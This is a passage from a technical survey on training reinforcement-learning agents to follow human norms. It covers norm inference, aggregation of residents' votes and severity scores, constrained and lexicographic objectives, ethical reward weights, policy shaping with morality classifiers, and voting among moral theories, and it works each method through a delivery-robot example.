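Kasenberg and colleagues prefer to have the agent learn the norm itself, as a formula in temporal logic. Their program searches for short formulas that the observed behaviour violates much less than random behaviour would. For example, a ban on flying would score nothing for a delivery robot on wheels, because random driving never violates it either. Each formula has a corresponding automaton that specifies what the agent must remember, so the agent learns this along with the rule.

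The search is slow. Kasenberg and colleagues did not recover the care robot's consent norm, which they expected to take a long time. They instead ran 50 trials on a small grid with demonstrators that followed random rewards and had no norms. Agents that followed the inferred norms often earned almost as much reward as the demonstrators. The researchers consider this a strength of the method, but it also weakens the claim that explicit norms supply reasons, because the program found rules that predicted the demonstrators' behaviour but played no part in producing it.

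Arnold and colleagues mention another approach: learning an automaton from sequences labelled acceptable or unacceptable. People's verdicts on whole deliveries could provide both labels, whereas demonstrations by well-behaved people provide only acceptable examples.

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little infer norms from acceptable examples alone by making cautious assumptions. In each state, the agent treats an action as obligatory if all the demonstrators observed there take it, permitted if only some do, and forbidden if none do. By comparing several demonstrations, the agent can also learn simple norms about sequences, such as that a shopper must get a basket and later pay. They report that in a simulated supermarket, their agent learned faster than standard methods and broke no norms.

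The method assumes that every action has its intended effect and that all the demonstrators follow the same norms. Scheutz and Little also acknowledge that an action the method labels "obligatory" may just be the most efficient one. If every carrier the robot observed took the road, the robot would treat taking the road as a duty, whatever the carriers' reasons. If one carrier crossed the garden with the owner's permission and the state didn't record that permission, the robot would conclude that crossing was always allowed.

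## Turning a collective judgement into a penalty or a constraint

Once the residents have judged it wrong to cross the garden, the designer has to decide how much that judgement should count in the robot's training. The simplest scheme makes the penalty proportional to the vote:

penalty = k × (share of voters who call the act wrong)

The shortcut earns 4 more reward than the road, so the robot stops crossing only if the penalty exceeds 4. With k = 5, three votes out of five produce a penalty of 3, and the robot crosses against the majority's judgement. With k = 20, two votes out of five produce a penalty of 8, so a minority can stop it.

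Any k between about 6.7 and 10 would make the robot follow the majority in this garden, but the same k could fail in another. The robot stops when the share of objectors exceeds its gain divided by k, so it takes more objectors to prevent an act that gains the robot more. With k = 8, three votes are enough to stop a crossing that gains 4, but even a unanimous vote will not stop a shortcut that gains 10.

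### Agreement and severity

Vote share measures how many people object, not how bad they think the act is. All five residents might think it slightly wrong for the robot to beep on a doorstep at seven in the morning, while only three think it gravely wrong to drive through a playground. The scheme would then penalise the beeping more.

The designer could instead ask each resident to score the severity of crossing from 0 to 10, and subtract the collective score from the robot's reward. (Treating one point of severity as one unit of delivery reward is a further choice, which the survey can't settle.) Suppose that two residents say 9 and three say 0. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, combine such scores by a method called ℓp-regression. It picks the collective score x that minimises

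[ Σ wᵢ |sᵢ − x|^p ]^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is voter i's score, wᵢ is that voter's weight, and p sets how much more a large disagreement counts than a small one. With equal weights, p = 1 gives the median and p = 2 gives the mean. As p approaches infinity, the result approaches the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores.

| p | Collective score | Return for crossing | Robot's route |
|---|---|---|---|
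| 1 | 0 | 6.0 | Garden |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.4 | Garden |
| ∞ | 4.5 | 1.5 | Road |

The robot switches to the road once p exceeds about 2.8. Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises the total disagreement, and p = ∞ egalitarian, because it minimises the largest disagreement. But minimising total disagreement doesn't necessarily minimise total harm, since at p = 1 the result would still be 0 however severe the two objectors thought the crossing was. At p = ∞, as under the egalitarian MaxHam rule, the number of people who give each score doesn't affect the result.

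Lera-Leri and colleagues illustrate the method with the European Values Study, a large survey of attitudes, treating each of 34 countries as a voter. They combine the countries' judgements of divorce and of adoption by same-sex couples, as well as the priority each country gives to religiosity over permissiveness, where 0.5 means indifference between the two.

| Weighting of countries | Priority of religiosity, p = 1 | Priority of religiosity, p = ∞ |
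|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.504 | 0.580 |
| By population | 0.444 | 0.580 |

At p = 1, weighting by population put permissiveness first and turned the collective judgement of adoption from negative to positive. At p = ∞, the weights drop out of the formula, so both rows give the same answer, 0.58. This is halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and Czechia's 0.22, and the other 32 countries have no effect on it.

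The case study also treats the number of people who hold a value as a measure of how strongly they hold it. It sets a country's priority for religiosity as the percentage of citizens who consider religion important in their lives, so a country where 60% are mildly religious counts the same as one where 60% are devout. The researchers say they meant only to show how the method works, and they didn't train an agent on the results.

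Nobody in the garden gave a score of 3.6 or 4.5. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, object that a single consensus may not represent anyone, and propose several agreements instead. Each person states their values and how far they are willing to move from them. An algorithm links people with similar positions, gradually brings those positions closer together, and cuts any link that would require too large a concession. It would probably split the five residents into a group at 9 and a group at 0.

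In tests on two sets of survey data, including the European one, people's own values were much closer to their group's agreement than to a single consensus. This is to be expected, since several agreements can fit a varied population better than one. The method would suit a personal assistant that each group could set up differently, but it doesn't settle whether the robot should cross the garden, because both groups of residents live beside it and the robot can't follow a separate rule for each.

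### Three ways to train the agent

Let R be the task return in an episode, V the number of violations, and E the average over episodes. The main training methods solve different problems:

- Weighted sum: maximise E[R] − w·E[V].
- Constrained Markov decision process: maximise E[R] subject to E[V] ≤ d.
- Lexicographic ordering: find the policies with the lowest E[V], then choose the one among them with the highest E[R].

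A weighted sum penalizes each violation by w. In the garden example, the robot crosses if w is below 4 and takes the road if w is above 4.

In a constrained process, the designer chooses the limit d and lets training find the penalty. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, give the usual procedure. The agent receives the task reward minus λ for each violation, where λ is known as a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the program adjusts it:

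λ ← λ + η (average violations − d)

The step size η sets how fast λ changes, and the program keeps λ between 0 and a fixed maximum. Suppose d is 0.25, η is 0.1, λ starts at 0 and the robot fully adapts to each new value. At first the robot crosses on every delivery, so λ rises by 0.075 per round and passes 4 after 54 rounds. The robot then takes the road, and λ falls by 0.025 per round until crossing is the better option again. One round of crossing raises λ as much as three rounds on the road lower it, so the robot crosses about a quarter of the time.

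The limit allows this. A robot that crosses in a quarter of episodes averages 0.25 violations and a return of 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3, which is better than the road's 2. If a quarter of its deliveries pass the same garden, it could cross that garden every time and leave all the others alone. That garden's owner would get no benefit from the robot avoiding the others. A limit of zero removes this problem because the number of violations can't be negative, so an average of zero means there are none.

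A designer who wants to allow some violations can set the limit for each episode instead. Singh and colleagues distinguish between applying a rule to averages and applying it to each episode separately. Suppose the task return counts only if violations don't exceed 0.25. A robot that crosses the garden a quarter of the time keeps its full average return of 3 if the rule applies to averages. If the rule applies to each episode, every delivery through the garden earns 0, so the same robot averages 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and would do better to stay on the road.

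The three methods can also produce different behaviour when there is a compromise available. Suppose that another route runs along the edge of the garden, counts as half a violation and brings a return of 3:

| Training target | What the robot does | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Always the garden if w < 4, always the road if w > 4 | 6 or 2 |
| At most 0.5 violations on average | The garden half the time, the road half the time | 4 |
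| At most 0.5 violations in every episode | Always the edge | 3 |

No weight w makes the edge the best choice, because it beats the road only if w is below 2 and the garden only if w is above 6. So a designer who tries every weight will never find the compromise that the residents might have preferred.

### Putting compliance first

Lexicographic ordering works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, illustrate it with two policies whose returns on three objectives are (3, 4, 5) and (3, 5, 3). If the objectives are ranked in the order listed, the second policy wins, because the policies tie on the first objective and it scores higher on the second. If the third objective is ranked first, the first policy wins because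 it scores 5 on that objective and the other scores 3.

In the garden, this ordering keeps the robot on the road whether the shortcut gains 4 or 4,000. If some policy avoids all violations, a constraint with a limit of zero has the same effect. When violations are unavoidable, no policy can meet the constraint, but the ordering still picks a policy with as few violations as possible.

A strict ordering can also make an agent useless. If every route carries a one-in-a-million risk of a violation and staying at the depot carries none, the robot will never leave the depot. Singh and colleagues use a softer version with a tolerance τ, which scores each episode by

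u = σ(s(τ − V)) · R − ρV

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the first term counts almost all of the task return when V is below τ and almost none when V is above it. The setting s controls how sharp the switch is, and ρ is an extra penalty for each violation. In the strictest version, s is 12, τ is 0.5 and ρ is 10, which gives the road a score of about 2 and the garden about −10. Because the switch is smooth, a large enough return could still give a violation the higher score, but in this example the return for crossing would have to exceed about 4,850.

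To train on this score, the program rewards the agent at each step with the change in u since the previous step. These changes add up to the episode's score. The agent also has to observe its running totals, because the best action may depend on whether it has already used up its allowance.

### How large a penalty is large enough

A weighted sum is the simplest of the three to train, because ordinary Q-learning can maximise it, but the designer needs an ethical weight large enough that the agent never gains by acting unethically. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, show how to calculate one. Their ethical reward is −1 for each norm the agent violates, plus up to 1 for a praiseworthy action. A policy is ethical if it never violates a norm and earns as much praise as any policy can, and "ethical-optimal"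 if no other ethical policy has a higher task return.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the convex hull, which contains every policy that is best for some positive weight.
2. Take the policy on it with the highest ethical return, and the runner-up.
3. Find the weight at which the two policies have equal totals. Any larger weight makes the more ethical one best.

If the more ethical policy has task return T₁ and ethical return E₁, and the runner-up has T₂ and E₂, the weight must satisfy

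w > (T₂ − T₁) / (E₁ − E₂)

In the garden, the road has returns of 2 and 0 and the shortcut has 6 and −1, so 2 must exceed 6 − w, which means w must exceed 4. The inequality has to hold from every state, so in a larger environment the designer uses the highest lower bound on w from any state.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the example of an agent whose way to work is blocked by rubbish. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer.

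| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside, even if it hits the other agent | 4.67 | −0.50 | Below 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent, without always using the bin | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Always take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | Above 7 |

With the chosen weight of 7.1, an agent trained by Q-learning learned to use the bin. A weight of 6 would have been enough to enforce the ban on hitting the other agent. The additional weight is meant to make the agent do something praiseworthy that no norm requires.

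Their theorem covers any environment with a finite number of states and actions. If at least one ethical policy exists, the method produces a reward under which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal. This works because only finitely many policies need checking, and each unethical one falls short of the best ethical return by a definite amount. A large enough weight makes the loss from each shortfall larger than anything the agent could gain from it. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) states a similar result for an agent with a single reward signal for compliance.

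The assumption that an ethical policy exists can fail when norms come from majority votes. The three residents' votes required the robot to deliver the parcel today, keep off the garden and keep off the road, and it could not do all three. The theorem also requires the agent to find the optimal policy or, in Dargasz's restatement, to come close enough to it. Finally, the theorem assumes that the ethical reward is given, so if the designer has misread the residents' verdicts as a rule about trespass when they were worried about the plants, a sufficient weight will fully enforce the wrong rule.

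Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that too large a weight can stop agents from learning their task, so skipping the calculation and setting the weight at a million is risky. Because the exact method doesn't scale to large environments, they replace it with a search. They first train a reference policy that puts ethics strictly first. Then they try a weight halfway between 0 and 10, train again, and check whether the new policy is about as ethical as the reference. If it is, they try a smaller weight, and otherwise a larger one.

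They tested this in a game where five agents gather apples to survive, and the efficient gatherers can donate their surplus to a shared box. Six rounds of search gave the ethical reward a weight of 2.5 in one version of the game and about 1.7 in another. With these weights, all five agents survived in 100% and 98% of runs, compared with 10% and 66% when the weight was zero. A weight of 5 reduced the agents' task returns and barely improved their ethical returns. The search accepted any weight that brought the total ethical return within 4 points of the reference, which is roughly 10% of the reference total in one version and 14% in the other, so the result is a good approximation but doesn't have the theorem's guarantee.

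### How many objections should forbid an act

An ethical weight depends on how tempting the violation is, so the number of votes against crossing no longer affects the size of the penalty. The vote only determines whether there is a norm to enforce. The threshold for forbidding an act therefore matters much more than it did when each extra vote added a little to the penalty.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies this as a problem of collective consent. Each voter ranks or scores the options and says which ones are acceptable. Society can then permit all, some or none of them. The simplest rule permits an option if at least a fixed share of voters, α, find it acceptable. If three of the five residents object to crossing and two accept it, a 50% threshold forbids crossing and a 40% threshold permits it. At 90%, one objector is enough to forbid it.

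Dong and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only ones with all of these properties:

- They judge each option without regard to the others.
- They treat options alike if every voter values them equally.
- They treat all voters alike.
- They never withdraw consent from an option because another voter has come to accept it.

The proof doesn't determine the value of α, which is left to the application. A designer could reasonably base it on severity, for example by requiring 90% acceptance for acts that could injure someone and 40% for acts that are merely annoying.

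A threshold can't tell whether the objectors are a scattered group with mild complaints or a united minority for whom the act is one of the worst options. Dong and colleagues therefore consider giving minorities a veto. Under their preferred rule, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, a group can block an option that none of its members accept if

(size of the group) / (number who accept the option) > 1 − (share of options that everyone in the group prefers)

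In the earlier example, three residents ranked the garden first and two ranked it last, behind the road and waiting. If only the first three find crossing it acceptable, crossing passes a 50% threshold, but the other two can block it because the ratio of objectors to other residents, 2/3, is greater than 1 − 2/3. If only one resident objected, the ratio would be 1/4, which is less than 1/3, and the robot could cross. The rule never permits an option that more than half of the voters object to, because they can always block it.

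The veto depends on which options are on the list. If the company added three routes that the two objectors disliked even more than the garden route, they would prefer only two of the six options to the garden and would lose their veto. This dependence results from giving up the first property in the list above.

Dong and colleagues also consider a stricter principle, under which an option that everyone accepts rules out any option that someone rejects. If all five residents accept the road, a single objector could keep the robot out of the garden. That seems sensible when the road adds only a few steps. But if everyone also accepts the robot staying at the depot, one objector could forbid any delivery.

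The researchers compared the rules on five datasets. In 37 of 60 elections built from a survey on kidney allocation, a 50% threshold permitted an option that a minority could have blocked under a veto proportional to its size. In all 60 elections, the proportional veto permitted an option that fewer than half of the voters accepted. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core avoided both faults in every dataset, as the proofs guarantee. Both faults are common in this kind of data, though the researchers had to infer what the kidney voters found acceptable from their estimated preferences. They also assume that voters are honest, but a resident who mildly disliked crossing could strengthen a veto against it by pretending that it was the worst option.

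If crossing fails the designer's chosen test, training can enforce the ban through a limit of zero or an ethical weight, or a shield can block the action. The severity scores are still useful when the robot can't avoid every forbidden act. A lexicographic ordering that replaces V with the total severity of an episode's violations would have the robot drive across an empty lawn rather than through a playground.

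## Agents trained on human moral ratings

A designer can train a single classifier on labelled descriptions of behaviour, rather than modelling each voter, and use it to evaluate the agent's proposed actions. Researchers first tried this in text adventures, games in which the player reads scene descriptions and types commands such as "open door". A classifier trained on sentences can evaluate these commands directly.

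### Labels from a children's comic

*Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) describes a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus always behaves improperly. The strip's creators had decided every verdict in advance, so there was no disagreement between raters to settle. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) reports that the classifier was up to 90% accurate on the strip, and 83% and 85% accurate on two other collections of text. It adds that the classifier's standards are those of one Western society at the time the strip appeared.

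The researchers used the classifier to guide agents in three small text worlds. In one, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery. Beating an informant and shooting the robber takes fewer steps than doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender, so the task reward alone favours violence. The classifier's output can depend heavily on how an action is worded, so the researchers had 50 Mechanical Turk workers write the descriptions, but the moral judgements still came from the comic used to train the classifier.

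Adding the classifier's score to the task reward proved hard to tune. One signal could outweigh the other, or the agent could settle on a compromise in which it neither finished the task nor behaved well. Al Nahian and colleagues had more success with policy shaping, in which the agent learns from the task reward but the classifier re-ranks the agent's options at every step.

### How policy shaping works

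Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, used a very simple form of policy shaping. Their agent uses Q-learning, and a morality model gives each action a score f(a) for how immoral it is. If the score is above a threshold τ, the program subtracts a fixed amount from the estimate Q(s, a):

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 if f(a) > τ, and otherwise Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a)

The agent then chooses by Q′. In these games, subtracting 10 is in effect a ban.

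In the garden example, the estimate is 6 for entering the garden and 4 for setting out along the road. If the model flags the garden, the estimate for entering it falls to −4 and the robot chooses the road. But the program must also use the adjusted values when it estimates future returns, or the robot will get stuck in a loop. After one step along the road, carrying on is worth 10 − 7 = 3, while turning back appears to be worth 5, because the unadjusted estimates assume that the robot will then cross the garden. The robot returns to the depot, avoids the garden and sets out along the road again, repeating this for ever. With adjusted estimates, turning back is worth only 1, so the robot carries on.

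### Twenty-five annotated games

Hendrycks and colleagues built their test from 25 adventures by Infocom, a leading games company of the 1980s. Graduate and undergraduate students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every morally significant event. Each mark records whether the event is good or bad, whom it affects, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. For example, theft scores 2 and murder scores 3.

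The students marked an event if it was relevant under at least one of five moral traditions, such as virtue ethics or utilitarianism, so they didn't have to reconcile the traditions. An act counted as bad if it was bad in some respect, even if other considerations might outweigh that. The games' own scoring was much less strict, and 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert-written walkthroughs were immoral.

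Hendrycks and colleagues used the students' marks to measure the main agent's behaviour, not to train it. The agent's morality model was a language model, RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on everyday moral scenarios from a collection called ETHICS. They say people across cultures largely agree about the scenarios in ETHICS, so it probably contains few disputed cases. To see how much the model's mistakes mattered, they also tested agents that could consult the students' marks. The table gives the total seriousness of each agent's bad acts towards others per episode, and the share of the available points it earned.

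| Agent | Immorality | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| No moral signal | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty of 0.5 in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty in the reward, students' marks | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, students' marks | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

Policy shaping reduced immorality by 39%. The paper's text gives 64%, which is roughly the reduction divided by the shaped agent's figure instead of the ordinary agent's. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for just over half of the reduction. Across the other 23 games, immorality fell by about a quarter, and in three games the shaped agent behaved worse than the ordinary one.

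Most of the remaining bad acts came from the morality model's errors, since policy shaping with the students' marks eliminated nearly all of them. The model answered only 63.4% of a hard set of test questions correctly. Its input was also limited to the agent's command with the word "I" in front. A sentence like "I cross the garden" gets the same score whether or not the owner has consented, so this version of policy shaping cannot follow a norm that depends on consent. A penalty in the reward comes after the action and can take its consequences into account, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

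They tried two other variations. One subtracted an amount proportional to the model's probability that an action was immoral, with no threshold. This raised immorality to 2.42 and cut the points earned to 3.08%, because even the small probabilities assigned to harmless actions affected the agent's choices. The other replaced the morality model with one trained to judge how pleasant a situation is. Total immorality was higher, at 2.44, but the score for the most serious acts fell from 0.054 to 0.040. The question people answer when labelling the data can therefore affect which harms an agent avoids.

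Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that agents can behave more morally without performing worse, but all of their agents performed so poorly that their scores could not have fallen much. An agent that chose actions at random earned 0.88% of the points, and the best agents earned less than 4%. The expert walkthroughs include few unnecessary immoral acts and still score 14.12 for immorality, so finishing these games apparently requires considerable wrongdoing. A moral filter might therefore stop a more skilled agent from finishing them.

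Consulting a morality model before every move is also slow. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) compares policy shaping with an agent called GALAD, which chooses among candidate actions from a generator trained on transcripts of people playing text games. For policy shaping, the researchers used Delphi, a model trained on a large collection of everyday moral judgements. The original 11-billion-parameter version was too big to consult during play, and a version with fewer than a billion parameters still took up to five times as long as GALAD.

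### Learning from how people behave

*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes ethics shaping, which counts how often people take each action in each state and converts the counts into a "human policy". The method needs no ratings. In the experiments, each additional person who chose one action over another multiplied the odds in favour of that action by 19.

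If four carriers at the depot take the road and one crosses the garden, the margin of three gives odds of 19³, or 6,859 to 1, in favour of the road. A split of 503 to 500 would give the same odds, so this aggregation rule turns a narrow majority in a large crowd into near-certainty.

The program then compares the agent's policy with the human one. The agent receives a penalty if it favours an action that people almost never take, and a bonus for taking an action that it tends to neglect but people nearly always take. Both amounts grow with the difference between the two policies. In all other cases the reward stays the same.

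The researchers tested ethics shaping on three tasks. In the first, a robot fetches milk from across a room containing 16 babies, five of them crying. With shaping, the robot comforted more crying babies and ran over fewer quiet ones, and it learned the route about as quickly as it did without shaping. In the second, shaping led a car to hit far fewer injured cats, with no significant change in collisions or task reward. In the third, a car with shaping rescued more elderly people stranded in traffic but earned slightly less task reward.

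The "human" data in all three tasks came from a computer program. In the milk task, the program moved at random but followed two rules 95% of the time: comfort a crying baby when next to one, and don't cross a quiet one. In the task with the cats, it put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding other cars, an order many drivers would reject. The method can evidently recover rules that somebody has built into the data. Real behaviour is a harder test, because people also act out of habit or convenience, and the method would treat any near-universal habit as a moral norm.

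### Ratings as the whole reward

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* uses ratings from 20 people, who scored how ethical each of 50 actions was from 0 to 100. The actions included stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper and paying for a cup of coffee. The researchers averaged the ratings and used the result, with a little random variation, as the agent's reward. Averaging hides disagreement, because an action that half the raters score 0 and half score 100 earns the same reward as one that everyone scores 50.

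The agent's task was a multi-armed bandit problem, in which it repeatedly picks an action from a list and receives a reward, but its choice doesn't affect what happens next. There was no separate task reward that gave it an incentive to behave badly. The experiment measured how many bad actions, defined as those scoring below 50, the agent took while it was still learning. It had 1,000 turns with 25 of the actions, then faced the other 25 without further feedback.

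The agent's success depended on which actions it treated as similar. If it treats stealing a quarter as similar to refusing to pay a taxi driver, a low reward for one warns it off the other. In one comparison, the researchers gave the agent either people's judgements of similarity or a deliberately useless measure, the length of the description:

| Basis for similarity | Bad actions while learning | Bad actions with the new list | Mean score with the new list |
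|---|---|---|---|
| People's judgements | 38 | 18 | 71 |
| Length of description | 594 | 438 | 52 |

The researchers also tried similarity judgements from a range of language models. The closer these were to people's judgements, the better the agent tended to do on new actions. The same pattern held for most of nine other values, including honesty, fairness and loyalty, each rated by a separate group of 20 people. The exception was the difficulty of an action. The researchers suspect that difficulty varies too much from person to person for the average to represent a shared standard. The average might be just as uninformative for moral questions that divide people. The raters were also not a very varied group, since all were English-speaking internet users in the United States.

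### Two raters and a car that never turned left

Raters sometimes reward something the designer did not intend. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 scenarios in which a self-driving car cannot avoid a crash and must keep its course, swerve left or swerve right. A rule book gives the correct answer under two moral theories. The utilitarian answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians. The Kantian answer is always to keep course, so the researchers used that version only to check that the training worked.

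The human feedback came from two people recruited from a general college population, neither of whom had studied utilitarian or Kantian ethics. They chose the more ethically appropriate outcome in each pair they saw. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the answers and gave it 70% of the weight in the agent's reward, with a fixed safety reward making up the other 30%. They describe no separate step for settling disagreements between the two raters, and in a pooled model of this kind, opposite answers to the same question cancel out.

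The agent trained with this feedback gave the utilitarian answer in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers replaced the feedback with a reward they had shaped themselves, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The two figures may not be comparable. There were 40 test scenarios, so 42.5% means 17 correct answers, but no whole number out of 40 gives 90.3%. The higher figure must come from some other measurement, and it is the highest accuracy during training rather than the final result.

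Mbrice and colleagues attribute the fall to the raters' moral outlook. They say the agent chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half of the scenarios, because the raters had responded to perceived heroism. They also suggest omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by action more harshly than harm caused by inaction. They conclude that the agent had learned ethics as people practise it. Yet in a graph caption they blame a reward model that had overfitted to noise in the raters' preferences, which would make the result a technical failure.

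The agent's choices are easier to explain as a technical failure. It never swerved left, although left was the utilitarian answer in half of the 200 scenarios, but it did sometimes swerve right. Neither heroism nor a reluctance to act explains a preference for right over left. An agent that ignored the road and always swerved left would have agreed with the rule book 50% of the time. Testing the agent on mirror images of the scenarios could help decide between the explanations, since a moral preference should survive the reversal. Checking whether the agent agrees with the raters on pairs it had not seen in training could also help. The paper reports neither test.

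An agent that had learned the raters' preferences perfectly could still depart from the utilitarian rule book. Those departures would be errors if the designer had already settled on utilitarianism and wanted the raters to convey it. But then the designer chose the wrong raters and the wrong question, because these two people had not studied the theory and nobody asked them to apply it. If the aim was to learn what the raters thought, the 42.5% figure measures how often the agent agreed with a theory they had never endorsed, not how accurate it was.

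The designer would need an independent reason to think utilitarianism is correct before calling the raters mistaken. If a large and varied group consistently preferred self-sacrifice, that would be a finding about human morality, and a designer could not dismiss it as noise just because it conflicted with a rule book. Two people are too few to establish such a finding, and Mbrice and colleagues say they don't claim their result applies more widely.

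### Language models in place of voters

Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, replace the raters with a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Separate prompts instruct it to judge as a consequentialist, a deontologist, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and an advocate of social justice. At each step, the model receives a description of the situation and, for each of these five "moral clusters", divides belief among the available actions according to how good each one is. These five sets of beliefs are combined into a reward. The agent, which has already learned its task, then trains on this reward with a penalty for moving too far from its original policy.

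The combining rule comes from engineering, where it merges readings from several sensors. It first gives less weight to any source that conflicts with the others and adjusts for each source's uncertainty. It then applies Dempster's rule, which in the simplest case multiplies the sources' belief values and rescales the results to add up to 1. If each of five sources assigns 60% to the road and 40% to the garden, multiplication gives 0.6⁵ for the road and 0.4⁵ for the garden, which rescales to about 88% for the road.

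Both steps make sense for independent sensors, where one that disagrees with the rest is probably faulty. But a moral theory that disagrees with the other four may account for something they leave out, and this rule reduces its influence because it disagrees. The five clusters are also the same language model with different instructions, so they are not independent and can all make the same mistake when the model misreads a situation. Dubey and colleagues found that the model sometimes identified a sleeping baby to the right, stated that it should not wake the baby, and still recommended going right because that led towards the milk.

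They tested the system on smaller versions of two of the ethics-shaping tasks. In the milk task, the agent treated the babies almost perfectly but didn't always find the best route. A simple handwritten reward, +1 for a crying baby and −1 for a sleeping one, did better. In the driving task, a handwritten reward produced the most rescues but also far too many collisions and lane changes. An agent trained on "human" feedback rescued about ten people and had about four collisions. The language-model version rescued more people while still driving reasonably well. Both of these agents collided with more cars than one trained only to drive.

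The "human" feedback again came from a rule-based program, so the experiment shows only that the language model's advice worked better than one set of invented behaviour. Nobody asked people whether they approved of the agent's actions. Dubey and colleagues propose studying this next, recommend the method for routine, low-stakes tasks, and say that several human evaluators could eventually replace the language model.

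The results also depended on choices that voters would normally make for themselves. When the prompt told the model to be moral without naming a theory, the agent woke more sleeping babies and comforted fewer crying ones. With the consequentialist cluster alone, the agent mostly stayed in its lane and rescued fewer people than with the others. Replacing the sensor rule with a majority vote, an average or the highest single belief also changed the behaviour, and no alternative matched the sensor rule on every goal.

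On the epistemic reading, a language model could be an acceptable substitute if its outputs reliably matched the judgements of competent people. The morality model in the Jiminy Cricket experiments was at least trained on labelled scenarios and tested on others. The five clusters would need a similar test against human judgements on the tasks where they guide the agent.

Even if the system predicted people's answers perfectly, the procedural case for voting would not apply, because a prediction gives people no part in the decision. The five clusters represent theories that the researchers selected. They don't predict anyone's answers, and no survey established how many people hold each theory. If the delivery robot used this system, the garden's owner could not find out who had spoken for them, correct a false assumption about the garden or change their mind. The designer would also not hear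 objections that were not covered by any of the five prompts, such as a neighbour's complaint that the robot frightens her dog.

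## Voting over actions and over policies

Most of the methods so far combine people's judgements into one reward before the agent starts to learn. A designer can instead keep a separate reward for each voter and settle disagreements later, by a vote on what the agent should do.

The main reason for waiting is that different people's rewards may not share a scale. Suppose two residents score option x one point above option y, and a third scores y 100 points above x. If the scores are added, y wins by 100 points to 2. If the third resident had used a scale a hundred times smaller, x would have won by 2 points to 1, although nobody's favourite would have changed. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that a designer can't discover the right scale by watching people act, because doubling someone's rewards leaves their best policy the same.

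The third resident's 100 points for y may be sincere, for example if y would save their home. A method that ignores scale would then let a majority with weak preferences win, as majority rule does. Such methods make most sense when there is no way to compare one voter's points with another's.

### Moral theories as voters

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider a designer who doesn't know which moral theory is right. The voters in their framework are theories, not people. Each theory i has two components:

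- A choice-worthiness function, Wᵢ(s, a, s′), scores action a in state s when it leads to state s′. It takes the place of a reward.
- A credence, Cᵢ, is the degree of belief in the theory. The credences add up to 1.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected total choice-worthiness, under theory i, of taking action a in state s and then following the compromise policy, which may not be the best policy under that theory.

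The obvious way to combine the theories is to reward the agent with the credence-weighted sum, Σ CᵢWᵢ, but the agent's choice then depends on the scale of each theory's scores. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent flips a switch, which diverts it towards one person. Under a utilitarian theory, which counts everyone harmed, switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Under a deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, only harm that the agent causes counts, so switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. With equal credences, the sum favours switching when X is above 2. If switching scored −10 under the deontological theory, that theory would still rank the actions in the same order, but X would have to be above 11 for the sum to favour switching.

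Ecoffet and Lehman propose a principle of proportional say, under which a theory's influence depends on its credence, not its scale. They picture credence as the share of an imagined electorate that supports the theory. Every theory gets the same voting budget, and the program then multiplies each theory's votes by its credence.

The order of these two steps matters. Suppose that credence set the size of the budget instead, and that a vote of strength v used v² of it. Utilitarianism, with 60% credence, could cast a vote of √0.6 = 0.77 for switching, and deontology, with 40%, could cast √0.4 = 0.63 against. If a philosopher then split deontology into two versions, each with 20% credence and the same view of trolleys, their combined vote would be 2 × √0.2 = 0.89, and the result would reverse.

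### Voting with a budget

In the first of their two methods, Nash voting, a separate program votes on behalf of each theory. At every step:

1. Each program casts a positive or negative vote on every available action.
2. The agent multiplies the votes by the credences, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total.
3. Each program pays for the size of its votes from a budget that has to last the whole episode.

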